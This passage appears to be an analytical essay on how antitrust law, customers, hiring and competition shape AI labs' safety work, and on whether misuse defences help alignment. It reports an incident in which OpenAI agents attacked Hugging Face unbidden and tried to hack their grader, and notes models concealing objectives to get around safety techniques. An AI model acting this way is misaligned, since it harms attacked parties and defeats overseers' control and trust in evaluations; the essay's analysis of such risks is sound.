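Antitrust law can also discourage caution. In September, subscribers sued four developers, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked for a narrow legal exemption for conversations about safety.

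### What customers want

Business customers want a model that protects their data and resists prompt injection, so they probably encourage security work. But safeguards against misuse by other people can inconvenience these customers. For example, some refused the 30-day data retention that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 to detect abuse, and the company later changed the policy.

A very large customer may even demand fewer limits. Anthropic refused the US military's demand to use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

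Amodei thinks the job market creates a stronger commercial pressure for safety. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that rivals then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce, but his evidence is his own experience and he names no practice that spread this way.

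### The reasons laboratories give

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and gave two reasons, neither of which was misuse. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the July incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

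He did list the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among its risks, and linked to Anthropic's threat report. But he presented misuse as a known danger that called for continued work, and it was the July incident that had changed his mind. The Associated Press also attributed the debate about slowing down to fears that AI would escape human control. Some of the pressure came from the laboratories' own staff. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit and warned that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives".

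Stated reasons can be self-serving. A warning that a product may become uncontrollably powerful also advertises its power. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it. But Amodei also made a burdensome commitment alongside the warning, promising that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

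The companies do cite criminals when they explain account bans, identity checks and restricted access to hacking tools. The evidence therefore fits the narrower claim that misuse caused much of the growth in abuse prevention, some of the growth in security work, and little of the growth in alignment research.

### Whether work on misuse also helps alignment

Misuse could still have helped alignment research indirectly, if preventing misuse and aligning models require the same tools. Training from human feedback helps with both, but the result depends on what the raters reward. If they reward only obedience, the model will also obey a fraudster.

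The two goals can also conflict. A model that refuses criminals' requests has to decide for itself when to disobey, and developers do not want it to use that independence to resist correction.

The overlap is largest for agents. A criminal's agent and an agent that starts hacking on its own may run the same commands, so a classifier that checks commands could stop both. A classifier that detects only criminal requests would have missed the July attack, because nobody had requested it. Banning accounts and checking identities would not have helped either.

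Tools that read a model's internal activations are useful against both misuse and misalignment, but misalignment is harder, and methods that work well against dishonest users may fail against a deceptive model. Researchers building a probe for weapons questions can write as many dangerous and harmless examples as they need. For a deception probe, they need examples in which they know the model is really deceiving someone, which may be hard to tell with a capable model. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure alignment might decline as a result.

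### Gradual release and the race for customers

Critics argue that ChatGPT's success harmed safety by starting a race. *The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than two months later. In May 2026, Axios' *The death of AI idealism* described the founding principles of OpenAI and Anthropic as giving way to a fight for market share. Jan Leike's complaint that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety supports the critics, because he led the team that was short of computing power.

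Anthropic's plans for its stock market listing show the same pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company exists for "the long-term benefit of humanity" and that an independent trust will choose most of its directors. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, that Anthropic's main plan was to have AI build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to rivals if it didn't. He also read the filing as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

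Amodei accepts that commercial competition pushes standards down and that a leading laboratory speeds up the whole field. He argues that a leader can also raise standards, and that Anthropic has done more good than harm this way. Nobody can check that last claim directly, because it depends on what other laboratories would have done without Anthropic.

OpenAI replies to such criticism that gradual release reveals real risks. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argued that laboratory tests can't predict every way people will abuse a model, so developers have to learn from actual use. Its experience with GPT-3 supports this, since people used the model for medical spam, which had not been the company's main fear. Threat reports have also given outsiders a much better picture of scams than the workshops of early 2023 did.

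A company could learn from use without racing by releasing a model to a small group, studying what happens and then expanding access, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and both companies now do with their strongest hacking models. Gradual release is still a poor way to learn about rare disasters, because the first one may do enormous damage. Waiting for customers to find the problem would not have prevented the July attack, because it came from agents inside OpenAI.

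### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that laboratories are often the wrong place to stop misuse. They point out that a phishing email may contain the same text as a marketing email. The harmful part is usually the link or attachment, which the model may never receive. An email service can check the link, the sender and the attachment, whichever model wrote the text. Narayanan and Kapoor consider testing models for dangerous abilities more useful for giving such defenders early warning than for making the model itself safe.

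Their argument is strong for fraud. A scammer can replace a banned model with a downloaded one, but still needs an email service or dating platform to reach victims and a bank or cryptocurrency service to collect the money. In the earlier example, the scammer lost far more from a shortage of people to receive payments than from switching to a weaker model.

This argument is weaker for biological weapons, because making a vaccine takes much longer than blocking a bank transfer, and for hospitals that can't repair their software as fast as an agent can attack it. Model providers also see misuse that other companies miss. Apple and Google could act on the dating-app network partly because Anthropic told them about it.

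Outside defences also depend on who pays the losses. American banks have refunded few customers whom scammers talked into sending money, so they gain little from stopping such payments. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of these scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. That gives the bank holding the scammer's account a reason to close it, even if nobody finds out which model wrote the messages.
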